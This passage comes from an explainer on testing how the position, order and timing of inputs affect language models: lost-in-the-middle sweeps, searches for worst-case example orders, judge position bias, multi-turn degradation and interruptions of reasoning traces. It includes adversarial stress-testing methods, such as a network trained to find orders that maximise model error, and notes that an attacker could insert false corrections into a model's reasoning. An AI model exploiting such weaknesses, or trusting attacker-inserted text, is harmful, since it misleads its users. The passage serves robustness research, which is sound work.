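The evidence suggests that most of these models confuse similar tasks, and do so more often when the target is not last. It is much weaker evidence that they cannot use information in the middle of the context. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of position from that of distraction when the filler is unanswered questions. A tester could separate the two by giving every problem a unique label and naming the target's label at the end of the prompt, wherever the target is. If the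 drop disappeared, unclear marking would be the likely cause. If it remained, the tester could ask the model to copy out the labelled problem before solving it, to see whether it had found the right one.

The drops still matter for products that put many similar items in one context, such as a batch of customer emails. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be filler with other policy sentences about approval limits, which the agent could confuse with the sentence that applies.

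### When the middle is not the worst place

The worst depth can change with the length of the input. Veseli and colleagues tested six open models, which were weakest on information in the middle when the input filled up to half the context window. This pattern disappeared in fuller windows because scores at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below it, while scores at the end held steady. The beginning can therefore be the worst place in a nearly full window, and a tester who compares only the middle with the end will miss it. Not every model follows this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no weak region in either half-empty or nearly full windows, at least for simple facts.

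A sweep over length at a single depth can mislead too. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reuses Liu and colleagues' data to compare the effects of position and length in one model. Accuracy depended on where the answer was among 20 documents, but it hardly changed as the number of documents rose from 10 to 30 with the answer always in the first. The model did best when the answer was in the first document, so this result doesn't rule out a larger effect of length when the answer is in the middle. The position test used only 40 questions.

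On some tasks, models even appear to do best when the relevant information is in the middle of the context. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on United Nations reports of up to 128,000 tokens. The models did worst in the middle when they had to find particular words or write a missing paragraph, but most did best there when they had to choose the sentence that filled a gap.

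Li and colleagues do not take this as a sign that the models understood the middle well, because the models could have picked the right sentence by matching words. Sentences in the middle of these reports contain specific facts and names that match the text around them, while those near the beginning and end tend to resemble one another because they introduce or summarise. The models' average score on the task was only 21%. Because the sentences in the middle differed from those at the ends, this was not a strict sweep, and the curve reflects content as well as position.

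In the same study, accuracy depended on how far a gap was from the instructions. The instructions and answer options normally came after the report. When Li and colleagues moved them earlier, accuracy improved for gaps near the new position and fell for gaps farther away. Models may therefore do better on text at the end of the context partly because it is near the question.

Position may also matter less for other kinds of behaviour. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) evaluated the safety of 15 models in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* and found little evidence that the models did worse when the relevant information was in the middle of the context.

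### Why position affects the answer

Most of the models in these studies are transformers, which combine information through a process called attention. For each token, the model assigns weights to the tokens it has read so far, and those weights add up to one. Tokens with larger weights have more influence on what the model computes next. If the model gives a passage little weight when it processes the question, that passage may have little effect on the answer.

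Yi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Basin*, found that models give more attention to the first and last items in a series and less to those in between. To measure this, they fill a fixed template with k placeholder documents and a question, and record how much attention the question's tokens pay to each document. The average for document j over N such inputs is

a_j = (1/N) × Σᵢ (attention from the question to document j in input i)

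The values from a₁ to a_k form the model's attention profile. *Attention Basin* measures them in the first attention layer and reports that as few as 400 inputs are often enough for a stable profile.

Yi and colleagues then reordered documents to put the most relevant ones where attention was highest. This improved the results of ten models without any retraining, which shows that the attention profile helps predict good positions. It is weaker evidence that attention causes the effect, because moving a document to a position the model handles well would help regardless of why the model handles that position well.

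Attention may also explain why the filler matters so much. Attention weights add up to one, so attention to a similar problem leaves less for the target. Neutral prose would compete less, which fits the small drops that most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested showed with it. None of these studies tested this explanation directly on those models.

Several theories try to explain why attention would favour the two ends. One starts from the fact that each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Information from an early passage can reach the question through everything that comes after it, while the last passage is closest to the question. A passage in the middle has less of either advantage. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) derives a U-shaped curve from this kind of structure, but only under certain conditions,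 and it does not claim to explain every failure of real models. LLM Stats also describes theoretical work in which the U shape is present before training.

Training presumably matters too, since Gemini 2.5 Flash does not show the same dip. McKinnon suggests, without testing it, that the model may have improved through training on needle tests and changes in how it represents token order. Veseli and colleagues suggest, also without testing it, that the weakness in the middle is strongest in short inputs because models are trained mostly on short texts.

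*Mixing Matters* compares transformers with state-space models, which compress what they have read into a running summary, and with hybrids of the two. All three types did better with evidence at the end of the context, but they differed in how well they used evidence at the beginning. This may mean that the advantage of the end holds across more designs than the advantage of the beginning. However, the paper covers only a few models and describes these results as exploratory.

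A model can fail to use information in the middle of a long context because it doesn't find the information or because it can't reason with it. Veseli and colleagues separated these causes by pairing each reasoning question with a simpler question about a fact it depended on. A model's reasoning score varied much less with position when it got the simpler question right, and dipped clearly in the middle when it got the simpler question wrong. Qwen-2.5-32B answered 82% of the reasoning questions correctly in the first case and 38% in the second. Most of the position effect in reasoning therefore seems to come from failing to find the facts.

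A tester can add the same check to any depth sweep. With the refund agent, the tester would put the policy sentence at each depth and ask only what size of refund needs a manager's approval. If the agent correctly answers $200 at a depth where it often pays large refunds without approval, it can find the rule there, and the tester should look for the fault in how it applies the rule.

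## Changing the order of examples, options and instructions

A depth sweep moves one passage through otherwise fixed text. Many prompts contain several items of the same kind, such as solved examples, retrieved documents or answer options, and moving one of them shifts others. In these prompts, a placement is a complete order of the items. There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders of n items, so six examples have 720 orders and ten have 3,628,800.

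Orders also don't lie along a line, so a tester can't interpolate between them as with depths. If a model scores 90% at 40% depth and 88% at 60%, a tester can reasonably expect a similar score at 50%. But swapping two examples in an order of six can produce 15 different orders, and the model might score quite differently on any of them.

Suppose the invented refund agent's prompt included six solved cases. They could appear in 720 orders, and testing each order 200 times would take 144,000 runs, more than three times as many as the full grid of depths and steps. All 720 orders would probably be admissible, unless one case mentioned "the previous customer." Messages in a conversation or steps in a procedure allow far fewer orders.

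### Testing every order

Developers often put a few solved examples in a prompt to show the model what they want. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, tested every order of two to six such examples on Llama-3-8B, a small open model. They used 100 items from a dialogue task and 100 from a question-answering task, and scored each answer by how closely its wording matched a reference answer. For each item they calculated

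drop = (μ − ω) / μ

where μ is the item's average score over all orders and ω is its lowest. The drop was at least 50% for more than half the items on one task and for about 80% on the other.

These are per-item worst cases, so they don't show that any single order is bad for most items. Some of the drop may also be chance, because the lowest of up to 720 noisy scores tends to be low even if order has no effect.

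Adding examples raised the average score but could lower the worst-case score. The table shows scores out of 100 for a version of Llama-3-8B that Chen and colleagues trained further on 13 tasks and tested on four others.

| Examples | Orders | Average score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 57.3 | 49.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| 4 | 24 | 59.7 | 30.6 |

The worst case probably falls partly because it is the minimum over more orders. To find out whether extra examples make a model more fragile, a tester could sample the same number of orders for each number of examples. With 64 examples, the average rose to 68.1 and the worst case was 20.6, but the true worst case may be lower because nobody can test every order of 64 examples.

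A bad order for one item or model may be harmless for another. In *OptiSeq*, Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2025) tested all six orders of three examples and found that the best order varied between items and between models. When one item asked for Spanish-language action films and the services that stream them, Llama-3-8B chose the right sequence of software calls with only one of the six orders. Average accuracy varied across the orders by about 12 percentage points on tasks that involved choosing software calls, and by about 17 points on text classification.

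### A network that proposes bad orders

Chen and colleagues also trained a small network, P-Net, to propose a bad order of examples for each item without trying every order. The network receives the examples, the question and the correct answer, and turns each example into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. For every pair of examples i and j, it then computes a number Rᵢⱼ, meant to estimate how much harder the item would become if the two swapped places.

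The next step turns this table of numbers into an order. The Sinkhorn algorithm takes the exponential of every entry to make it positive, then repeatedly divides each row by its total and each column by its total. Eventually every row and column adds up to 1, so each entry can serve as the probability that a particular example takes a particular position. To draw an order, P-Net adds random noise to the original numbers and divides the results by a small constant before running the algorithm. This pushes one entry in each row and column close to 1 and the rest close to 0.

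The language model then answers the question with the examples in that order, and training adjusts P-Net to increase the model's error. P-Net could also increase the error by spreading its probabilities evenly, but this would blur the examples together instead of reordering them, so the training objective penalises it.

With six examples, a single proposal from the trained network replaces 720 trials. Chen and colleagues describe its success rate as close to that of exhaustive search for every number of examples, but they don't quantify the gap. The method needs access to the language model's weights, because the training signal has to pass back through the model. A tester therefore can't use it on a model available only through a commercial service.

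Chen and colleagues built P-Net mainly to make models more robust. When they trained Llama-3-8B against it, the worst-case score with four examples rose from 30.6 to 39.6 and the average from 59.7 to 63.1.

### Choosing an order on some items and checking it on others

A simpler method is to sample orders at random. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, used it to look for the best order of a set of examples. They scored each of 128 random orders on 1,000 development items, then tested the highest-scoring order on 500 other items from the same dataset. They repeated the process for ten sets of examples.

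The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much the benefit can vary. In DBPedia, the model sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. GSM8K is the set of school maths problems that Zhang and colleagues used in their depth tests.

| | Average order | Order chosen on development items | Best order on test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 32.6% | 63.7% | 64.3% |
| GSM8K | 65.8% | 66.9% | 69.6% |

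On DBPedia, the search nearly doubled accuracy. On GSM8K, it gained 1.1 of the 3.8 points that seemed to be available. Much of the remainder was probably luck, because the highest of 128 scores on the test items is partly due to chance. Li and colleagues report that their method recovers more than 95% of the best order's accuracy on tasks like GSM8K, but this model's average order already reached 94.5%.

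The same split works for finding the worst order:

1. Before the search, divide the items into a search set and a confirmation set.
2. Draw the random orders and score each one on the search set.
3. Take the order with the lowest score, or the lowest few.
4. Run them on the confirmation set, together with some fresh random orders for comparison.

The tester should report the score from the confirmation run, because the lowest score found in the search will usually be too low. Li and colleagues found little benefit from using more than about 250 development items, but they were looking for the best order rather than the worst.

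This procedure estimates the score at the worst fixed placement. It can't confirm worst cases for individual items, because an order that was bad for one item may not be bad for a new one. To confirm those, the tester has to rerun the same item in the same order.

Li and colleagues also tried using the best order from one dataset on another. Across nine models, the best order from GSM8K averaged 14.5% on MATH, a harder set of maths problems. An average order scored 14.8%, and the best order for MATH itself scored 18.8%. This is unsurprising because the two datasets used different examples, and the order only specified how to rearrange an alphabetical list. Testers will probably need to repeat the search for a worst order whenever the examples change.

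Changing the order of the examples often affected accuracy about as much as changing the examples themselves. Across all the models and datasets, the standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 points when the examples changed. For GPT-5 Nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, the figures were 2.3 and 2.0. The study didn't include the full-size model.

### When to enumerate, sample or learn

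Random sampling easily finds a bad order but rarely finds the very worst. If a share q of all orders are bad, the chance that m random orders include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

A random sample of 128 orders has a 99.9% chance of including one from the worst 5% and a 72% chance of including one from the worst 1%. Eight examples have 40,320 possible orders, so the sample has only about a 0.3% chance of including the single worst order.

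A learned search uses early results to decide which orders to try next. *PLR* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) gives each example a number θ and builds an order one place at a time. The probability that example i comes next is exp(θᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(θⱼ) over the examples not yet placed. The program draws a batch of orders, tests them, keeps the best-scoring fifth, adjusts the numbers to make similar orders more likely, and repeats. To look for the worst order, a tester would keep the lowest-scoring fifth instead. Unlike P-Net, this method needs only scores, so it also works on models whose weights are private.

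Batorski and Swoboda compared the method with random sampling, using the same number of candidate orders for both. On five classification tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, the version with four sets of θ values beat random sampling by 0.5 points with four examples, 1.3 with eight, 1.8 with sixteen and 0.8 with thirty-two. Four examples have only 24 possible orders, which left little room to improve on random sampling. With a single set of θ values, the method can't learn that an example does harm only when it comes straight after a particular other example. Using several sets partly fixes this.

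These results suggest a rough rule:

| Items | Orders | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 2 to 24 | Test every order |
| 5 or 6 | 120 or 720 | Test every order if runs are cheap; otherwise sample |
| 7 or more | 5,040 or more | Sample about 100 orders and confirm the worst |

Even with 100 items and one run each, testing all 720 orders of six examples takes 72,000 runs. Learning a bad order is worthwhile when there are at least eight items and a random sample has already shown that order matters. It is most useful against an attacker who could run the same search. A network like P-Net suits a tester who has the model's weights and wants a bad order for each item, while Batorski and Swoboda's method is simpler for finding one bad order for all items.

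Reducing the number of orders before searching also helps. Fixing one of six examples in first place leaves 120 orders instead of 720. Bhope and colleagues did this in a version of their method that needs less compute, but it improved accuracy less than trying every order did. Evaluators can also save runs by using arrays that cover every short sequence of events.

### Where the examples go in the prompt

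A tester can also move the whole block of examples without changing their order. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tried four positions for a block of five examples: the start and end of the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and the start and end of the user message. They tested ten open models on eight tasks.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the models averaged 34% without examples, 45% with the examples after the question, and about 69% with the examples in any of the three positions before it. Those three positions did not differ significantly, and each was significantly better than the position after the question. These averages are safer to rely on than the paper's headline figure for the largest swing in accuracy, which the paper gives as 20 points in one place and 50 in another.

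When the examples come after the question, the context ends with a solved example, and the model may lose track of which question to answer. This apparently happened when Zhang and colleagues surrounded a maths problem with similar ones. A tester could check for this by repeating the question after the examples. If accuracy recovers, the examples themselves were probably not harmful.

The worst position also depends on the model and the task. Llama-3-70B did much better on GSM8K when the examples came after the question than when they came at the start of the system prompt. A developer who switches to a larger model should therefore retest the position of the examples.

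Four positions and 720 orders give 2,880 combinations. That is too many to test on most budgets, but a tester can still look for interactions between position and order by sampling from the full set.

### Answer options

A multiple-choice question with four options has 24 possible orders. A smaller test uses only the four rotations ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, which put each option in each position once. The tester has to score the content of the answer, because the letter of the correct option changes. The tester also has to edit or remove some questions, because "all of the above" makes sense only at the end and "both A and B" becomes wrong when those options move.

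The most useful breakdown is by the position of the correct option. A model that always picks the first option and a model that guesses at random both score 25% over the four rotations. But the former scores 100% when the correct answer comes first and 0% otherwise, while the latter scores about 25% in every position. Cobbina and Zhou cite earlier research in which ChatGPT showed such a preference, mostly favouring the labels that came early in a list.

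For a per-item worst case, a question counts as solved only if the model answers it correctly in every order tested. This rule also removes most lucky guesses, since a random guesser passes all four rotations on average only once in 256 questions. However, rotations barely change which options are next to each other. If the tester suspects that a tempting wrong answer does more harm directly before the right one, they need to run all 24 orders.

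### Models that judge two answers

Evaluators often ask a language model to choose the better of two answers. Two answers have only two possible orders, so evaluators can always try both. In this swap test, the model judges each pair once in each order and should choose the same answer both times.

Suppose a judge compares answers from systems X and Y to 100 questions. On 30 questions it picks whichever answer comes first. On the other 70 it chooses based on content, and picks X and Y 35 times each. X then wins 65% of the comparisons if its answer always comes first, and 35% if its answer always comes second. The judge favors neither system based on content, but a tester who used only one order would see a clear winner.

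Randomising the order would bring X's expected win rate back to 50%, but unlike the swap test, it wouldn't reveal that the judge ignored the content of 30 pairs. A sensible way to score the swap test is to count a win only when the same answer wins in both positions, and a tie otherwise. This gives X 35 wins, Y 35 wins and 30 ties.

Some judges also give different verdicts at random, which the tester can measure by running some pairs twice in the same order. If the verdict changes in 10% of those repeats and in 30% of the swaps, randomness could explain only some of the changes after swapping. Random changes should also favour the first and second positions about equally, so a clear lean towards one suggests that order affects the verdict.

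### Instructions spread over several turns

Users often give their instructions over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one piece per turn. One problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready, and later messages give the numbers. Another model played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation.

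Splitting an instruction might lose information, so the control condition put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance in this condition. When the pieces arrived over several turns, performance fell by an average of 39% across the 15 models, even though a correct answer at any turn counted as a success. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had similar losses. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse even when the instruction came in only two parts.

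Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times in each condition and calculated two measures from the scores:

- Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, an estimate of how well the model does in a good run.
- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, an estimate of the gap between good and bad runs.

Laban and colleagues found that spreading the instructions over several turns reduced models' aptitude by 16% on average and increased their unreliability by 112%. They conclude that models lose some ability but mainly become less reliable.

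That conclusion is hard to support on the four tasks where each run is scored as either right or wrong. If a model solves one instruction in three of ten runs and another in seven, both instructions have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, even though their average scores differ. Percentiles are more informative on tasks with partial scores. The 10th percentile also has an advantage over the minimum because it doesn't keep falling as the tester adds runs.

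Newer models seem to do slightly better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test in 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward, and the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The comparison may not be exact, because the article gives the baseline for the new drop as the single message with all the pieces, while the baseline for the original 39% was the unsplit instruction. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* provides the code, so testers can run the experiment on other models.

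The drop reflects more than timing, because the model's own replies now sit between the pieces. Laban and colleagues found that models often attempted a full answer too early and then relied on it after learning more. When the user repeated all the pieces in a final message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 90.9% it scored when given the same pieces in a single message at the start. Since the final message contained everything the model needed, the earlier conversation probably caused most of the remaining gap.

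*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests this more directly by having each model answer every turn both with and without its earlier replies in the context. If removing the replies restores the score, the tester can attribute the drop to them. If it doesn't, the more likely cause is how the information is spread out.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) warns that giving the pieces of a task in random order can make the task incoherent, for example by changing a variable before defining it, so it keeps them in logical order. It criticises Laban and colleagues for shuffling the pieces at random, although their paper describes a simulated user who picks whichever piece fits the conversation best.

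A tester who wants to measure the effect of order should keep the wording of every piece fixed and write the orders in advance, rather than let a simulated user choose them. The tester should also check that the task has the same answer in every order. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* removed 17 of 103 problems before its experiment because they either duplicated earlier material or seemed to change meaning when split. If an instruction has five pieces and the general request always comes first, the other four have 24 possible orders, few enough to test them all.

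## Changing when an input arrives during a model's reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and a new input can arrive at any point. A user might correct a mistake in the question or ask for an answer sooner. By then the model has written part of a solution, and that text can help or hinder it. To find the worst moment, a tester can replay the same reasoning and interrupt it at different points.

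### How to run the sweep

1. Run each test item without interruption and save the full reasoning trace. Call its length T tokens.
2. Choose cut points as fractions of that length. For a cut at fraction X, keep the first X × T tokens and delete the rest. A cut at 0.3 in a 10,000-token trace keeps the first 3,000.
3. Insert the input at the cut, with the same wording at every cut point.
4. Let the model continue to a final answer. Sample several continuations, because the model may recover in one and not in another.
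5. Calculate the accuracy at each cut point, A(X) = Pr(the final answer is correct, given a cut at X). The share of correct continuations estimates it.
6. Count the tokens written after the cut as well, because a model may recover only by reasoning for much longer.

The clean run for this sweep continues from the same cut with nothing inserted. Saving several traces for each item also helps, because continuations from one trace share everything before the cut. Even a hundred of them can't show whether the model would have handled the input better after a different line of reasoning.

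The tester has to know whether the input changes the correct answer. Suppose the refund agent needs a manager's approval for refunds above $200, and it is reasoning about a $180 refund when the customer corrects the amount to $240. The agent now needs approval. If the tester instead inserts a false sentence into the trace, such as "approval is needed only above $300," the correct decision stays the same. The tester needs to sweep the timing of these two kinds of input separately, because the worst moment may be near the start of the trace for one and near the end for the other.

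### Stopping the model, hurrying it or changing the problem

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, ran this kind of sweep with cuts at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their main results are for three open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. They also tested a larger GPT-OSS and models from two other families. The tasks were 500 problems from GSM8K, the harder maths set MATH-500, competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They ran each AIME problem 16 times and the others once.

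One kind of interruption, a forced stop, ended the model's reasoning and made it answer. Accuracy was generally higher when the stop came later. After early stops on the harder tasks, models often continued reasoning inside the answer, which Wu and colleagues call reasoning leakage. This could make the answer ten times its normal length. A stricter version required the answer immediately in a set format. This usually shortened the answers to maths problems and lowered accuracy, but in programming tasks the models often continued their reasoning in code comments. Accuracy after an early stop can therefore overstate how much of the problem the model had solved by then.

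A model asked to hurry could still continue reasoning. The request did little harm on the easier maths problems, but it reduced accuracy by up to 30% on AIME and LiveCodeBench. Much of the loss came from what Wu and colleagues call panic, in which the model ends its reasoning almost at once and gives a wrong answer. They measured it by counting runs in which the model closed its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining context. For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME, the panic rate was 27% at the 0.1 cut, 31% at 0.3, 19% at 0.5, 11% at 0.7 and 5% at 0.9, so the worst moment to hurry this model was fairly early. On LiveCodeBench, its rate stayed between 5% and 8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B had a higher panic rate than the 20B version.

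The third kind of interruption changed the problem. Wu and colleagues altered the numbers or conditions in each maths problem, gave the model the altered version, and inserted a correction partway through its reasoning. In one problem, the 12 best readers in each of four school grades try an escape room, six at a time, for 45 minutes per group, which takes 360 minutes in total. The correction changes the numbers to 10 readers per grade and eight at a time, so the answer becomes 225 minutes.

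The corrected problem is always the original one from the benchmark, so the model's ordinary benchmark score is the baseline. But a model that had memorised the benchmark could give the original answer without using the correction. To check for this, Wu and colleagues gave models the altered problems with no correction. The models almost never gave the original answers, so memorisation probably doesn't explain their successes.

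Accuracy generally fell further the later the correction arrived, and the largest drop was 60%. The main failure was self-doubt, in which the model questions whether the correction is right and continues with the old problem, even though the system prompt had told the models to expect updates. Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the errors after corrections at the 0.3 cut to self-doubt, though GPT-OSS showed little of it. GPT-5 labelled the errors, and its labels matched the researchers' in 44 of the 50 cases they checked by hand.

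Adding a short instruction right after the correction removed the loss on GSM8K and MATH-500 for the three main models and reduced it on AIME and LiveCodeBench. The instruction was written as if the model were stating that it had verified that the update came from the user and needed to revise its reasoning. A reworded version worked about as well. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model in the extra tests, still scored below its uninterrupted baseline.

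All the corrections in the study were genuine. Because the instruction tells the model to trust the inserted text, it could do harm if that text were false or came from an attacker. A developer should repeat the sweep with false corrections before relying on the instruction in a product.

### Altering the model's own reasoning

von Recum and colleagues kept the problem the same and altered the model's reasoning. Their main experiment used nine open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) and 600 competition maths problems. With seven alterations, five moments and eight continuations each, this came to 168,000 continuations per model, or about 1.5 million in total. They also ran 231 science problems and 326 logic problems.

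Models usually recovered from alterations to their reasoning. QwQ-32B still scored about 99% on the maths problems whenever a wrong step was added to its reasoning. Early alterations generally did more harm than late ones, but not for every model. The table shows some of the larger effects on the maths problems.

| Model and alteration | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-Deep-32B, start of unrelated reasoning | 48.7% | 59.8% | 71.3% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
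| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, reworded reasoning | 81.3% | 87.9% | 91.5% | 94.0% | 96.9% |
| QwQ-32B, unrelated Wikipedia text | 84.7% | 81.7% | 82.4% | 79.7% | 76.5% |

QwQ-32B did worst when the Wikipedia text arrived late in its reasoning. A tester who averaged over all nine models would miss this. A tester who expected early alterations to be the worst, and so tested only those, would overestimate QwQ-32B's robustness.

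The rewording was meant to be harmless, but it caused the most consistent drop in accuracy. One likely reason is that it removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check." These normally appeared in about 15% of a trace's sentences, but in only about 8% of the sentences the models wrote after the rewording. The rewording may also have lost some content, since GPT-5.1 judged only 93 of 100 reworded maths traces equivalent to the originals. A tester who used rewording as a control would therefore underestimate the damage from other alterations.

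Doubt also seems to help models recover. On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after each alteration. When the alteration was the start of unrelated reasoning, the share of problems on which models mostly recovered rose by 20.5 percentage points at the 0.1 cut and by 6.7 points at the 0.9 cut.

Recovery can take much more reasoning. After the Wikipedia text, reasoning was on average more than three times its original length, wherever the text appeared. In a product with a tight token limit, many of these recoveries could become failures, and a chart of accuracy alone would not show this risk.

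The effect also depends on the kind of alteration. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 models on maths problems with five kinds of altered reasoning. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy when the reasoning contained a maths error, while unnecessary steps reduced accuracy by at most 6%.

### Why one study finds late inputs worse and the other early ones

An update changes the correct answer, so the later it arrives, the more of the model's existing work is based on the wrong problem. An alteration doesn't change the correct answer, so when one arrives late, the model only has to reject one bad step, because most of a correct solution is already in the trace. When an alteration arrives early, the model has little correct work to return to.

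Time to recover is part of the explanation, but it can't explain why early and late alterations differed in their effects. The models could continue reasoning after every cut, and an early alteration left them at least as much room to detect the problem as a late one. If remaining time had mattered most, early alterations should have done the least harm.

Differences between the models are also an unlikely explanation, because both studies tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On von Recum and colleagues' maths problems, it scored higher at the 0.9 cut than at the 0.1 cut for all seven alterations. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it generally did worse with later corrections, as the main models did. The two studies used different problems, though, so a stricter test would insert both a correction and an alteration into the same traces.

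Doubt also has opposite effects in the two studies: it helps a model reject a false step but can make it reject a genuine correction. Training a model to distrust anything inserted into its reasoning might therefore improve its results on one test and worsen them on the other. A developer who wants a model to handle both situations needs to run both sweeps.

Some evidence suggests that late alterations can do more harm than early ones, even when the correct answer stays the same. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, put errors into correct solutions and had models continue from the error. Later errors led to wrong answers more often. The test problems included GSM8K, whose solutions take only two to eight steps, so a late error may leave the model few steps in which to catch it. The models also had not been trained to write long reasoning traces.

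A late error may also do more damage simply because it falls where the answer is stated. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models finished solutions to GSM8K problems, which normally end by stating the answer. Corrupting the final third of the solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the sentence stating the answer and kept all the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. In another test, when the reasoning was correct but the stated answer was wrong, several models with about 7 billion parameters almost always got the problem wrong, while Qwen 2.5-32B followed the wrong answer only about 1% of the time.

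Garcia's models read a completed solution instead of continuing their own, so the result doesn't apply directly to interrupted reasoning. But it suggests another reason why late alterations did little harm in von Recum and colleagues' study. At the 0.9 cut, many traces may have contained the correct answer before the altered step, and the model could have copied it.

Forcing the model to stop at the same cut, without altering its reasoning, would help to test whether it had already found the answer. If it already answers correctly 90% of the time when stopped there, high accuracy after an alteration shows only that it kept that answer. The tester should use the strict version of the stop, or leaked reasoning will spoil the comparison. Garcia also recommends asking the question with no reasoning supplied, checking where the answer appears in the text, and corrupting each part of the solution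 in turn.

### Five correct out of eight, or eight out of eight

von Recum and colleagues mainly counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations were correct. They also reported a stricter measure that required all eight. The choice makes a large difference. Suppose each continuation succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of eight successes is p⁸, and the chance of at least five is the sum of C(8, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁸⁻ᵏ for k from 5 to 8, where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the eight continuations.

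| Success rate of one continuation | At least 5 of 8 correct | 8 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 81% | 6% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 43% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 92% |

If an interruption lowers a model's success rate from 99% to 90%, failures become ten times as common. The five-of-eight measure hardly changes, while the eight-of-eight measure falls from 92% to 43%. The five-of-eight measure is good for finding interruptions that usually make a model fail, because one chance failure doesn't change the result. It is a poor way to judge whether an agent can safely issue refunds, where even one failure in ten would be unacceptable.

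But the strict measure can make a reliable model look fragile. A model that succeeds 98% of the time will pass all eight continuations on only 85% of problems, even if the interruption has no effect. The strict score also falls as the tester adds continuations, just as a worst-case score falls as the tester adds placements. The tester should report either measure beside the same measure for clean continuations. For a product that gets one attempt, the most useful figure is the share of correct continuations, which the tester can calculate from the same data.

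### Relative, sentence-level and absolute cut points

Relative cut points require knowing how long the full trace is. The tester knows this because the trace is already on file, but someone using a live system can't tell whether a model that has written 5,000 tokens is 20% or 90% of the way through. A finding that updates are most harmful at 0.9 of the trace therefore can't be turned directly into a rule for when a product should accept them.

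An absolute cut, such as one after 5,000 tokens, works in a live system. But shorter traces never reach the cut, so the ones that do tend to come from harder problems, much as late time-outs reach only the refund agent's longer runs.

Wu and colleagues sorted their AIME problems into eight groups by the length of the uninterrupted trace, a rough measure of difficulty, and compared absolute cut points within each group. Later updates were harder to recover from in every group, but the damage did not grow evenly, and some stretches of the trace were more sensitive to updates than others.

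A cut can also fall in the middle of a sentence or calculation. Wu and colleagues checked whether this mattered by moving the cuts to the nearest paragraph break, which they call a sentence-level interruption. The trends on maths problems stayed the same for forced stops and updates, which is reassuring, but the check covered only one model, Qwen3-8B.

A tester could also interrupt the reasoning at a particular event, such as the first time the model writes down its eventual answer. Comparing corrections inserted just before and just after that point would show whether settling on an answer makes a model less likely to accept a correction.

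### Easy problems and closed models

Von Recum and colleagues measured their high recovery rates on problems that all nine models had already solved. One of those models had only 1.5 billion parameters, so many of the problems were probably easy for the larger ones. Wu and colleagues found that forced stops had almost no effect on the AIME problems with the shortest traces, and that hurrying the models did the most harm on the harder benchmarks. A model that recovers from nearly every alteration on easy problems may therefore do much worse on problems near the limit of its ability.

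For each model, a tester could keep the problems it solves in, say, 40% to 80% of clean runs, and measure the drop from that baseline. Models are then tested on different problems, which makes them harder to compare, so it's best to run a shared set as well.

Both studies used open models because the tester has to edit the reasoning trace and make the model continue from it, which most commercial services don't allow. As a substitute, Wu and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's built-in reasoning and asked it to write out its thinking in its answer. Leakage, panic and self-doubt all appeared, but the model was much less capable in this mode, and they warn against treating the results as a test of its normal reasoning.

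An outside tester can still cancel a closed model's response and send the correction as a new message. But if the service discards the unfinished reasoning, the model starts over, and the test no longer measures the effect of interrupting its reasoning. For most closed models, only the developer can run the full sweep.

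## Changing the step at which a fault or message reaches an agent

The timing of a fault affects how much an agent can still repair. A model that receives a correction during its reasoning can discard what it has written, but an agent may already have sent an email or paid a customer. To find the worst step, a tester injects the same fault or message at different steps and follows each run to its end.

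### How to run the sweep

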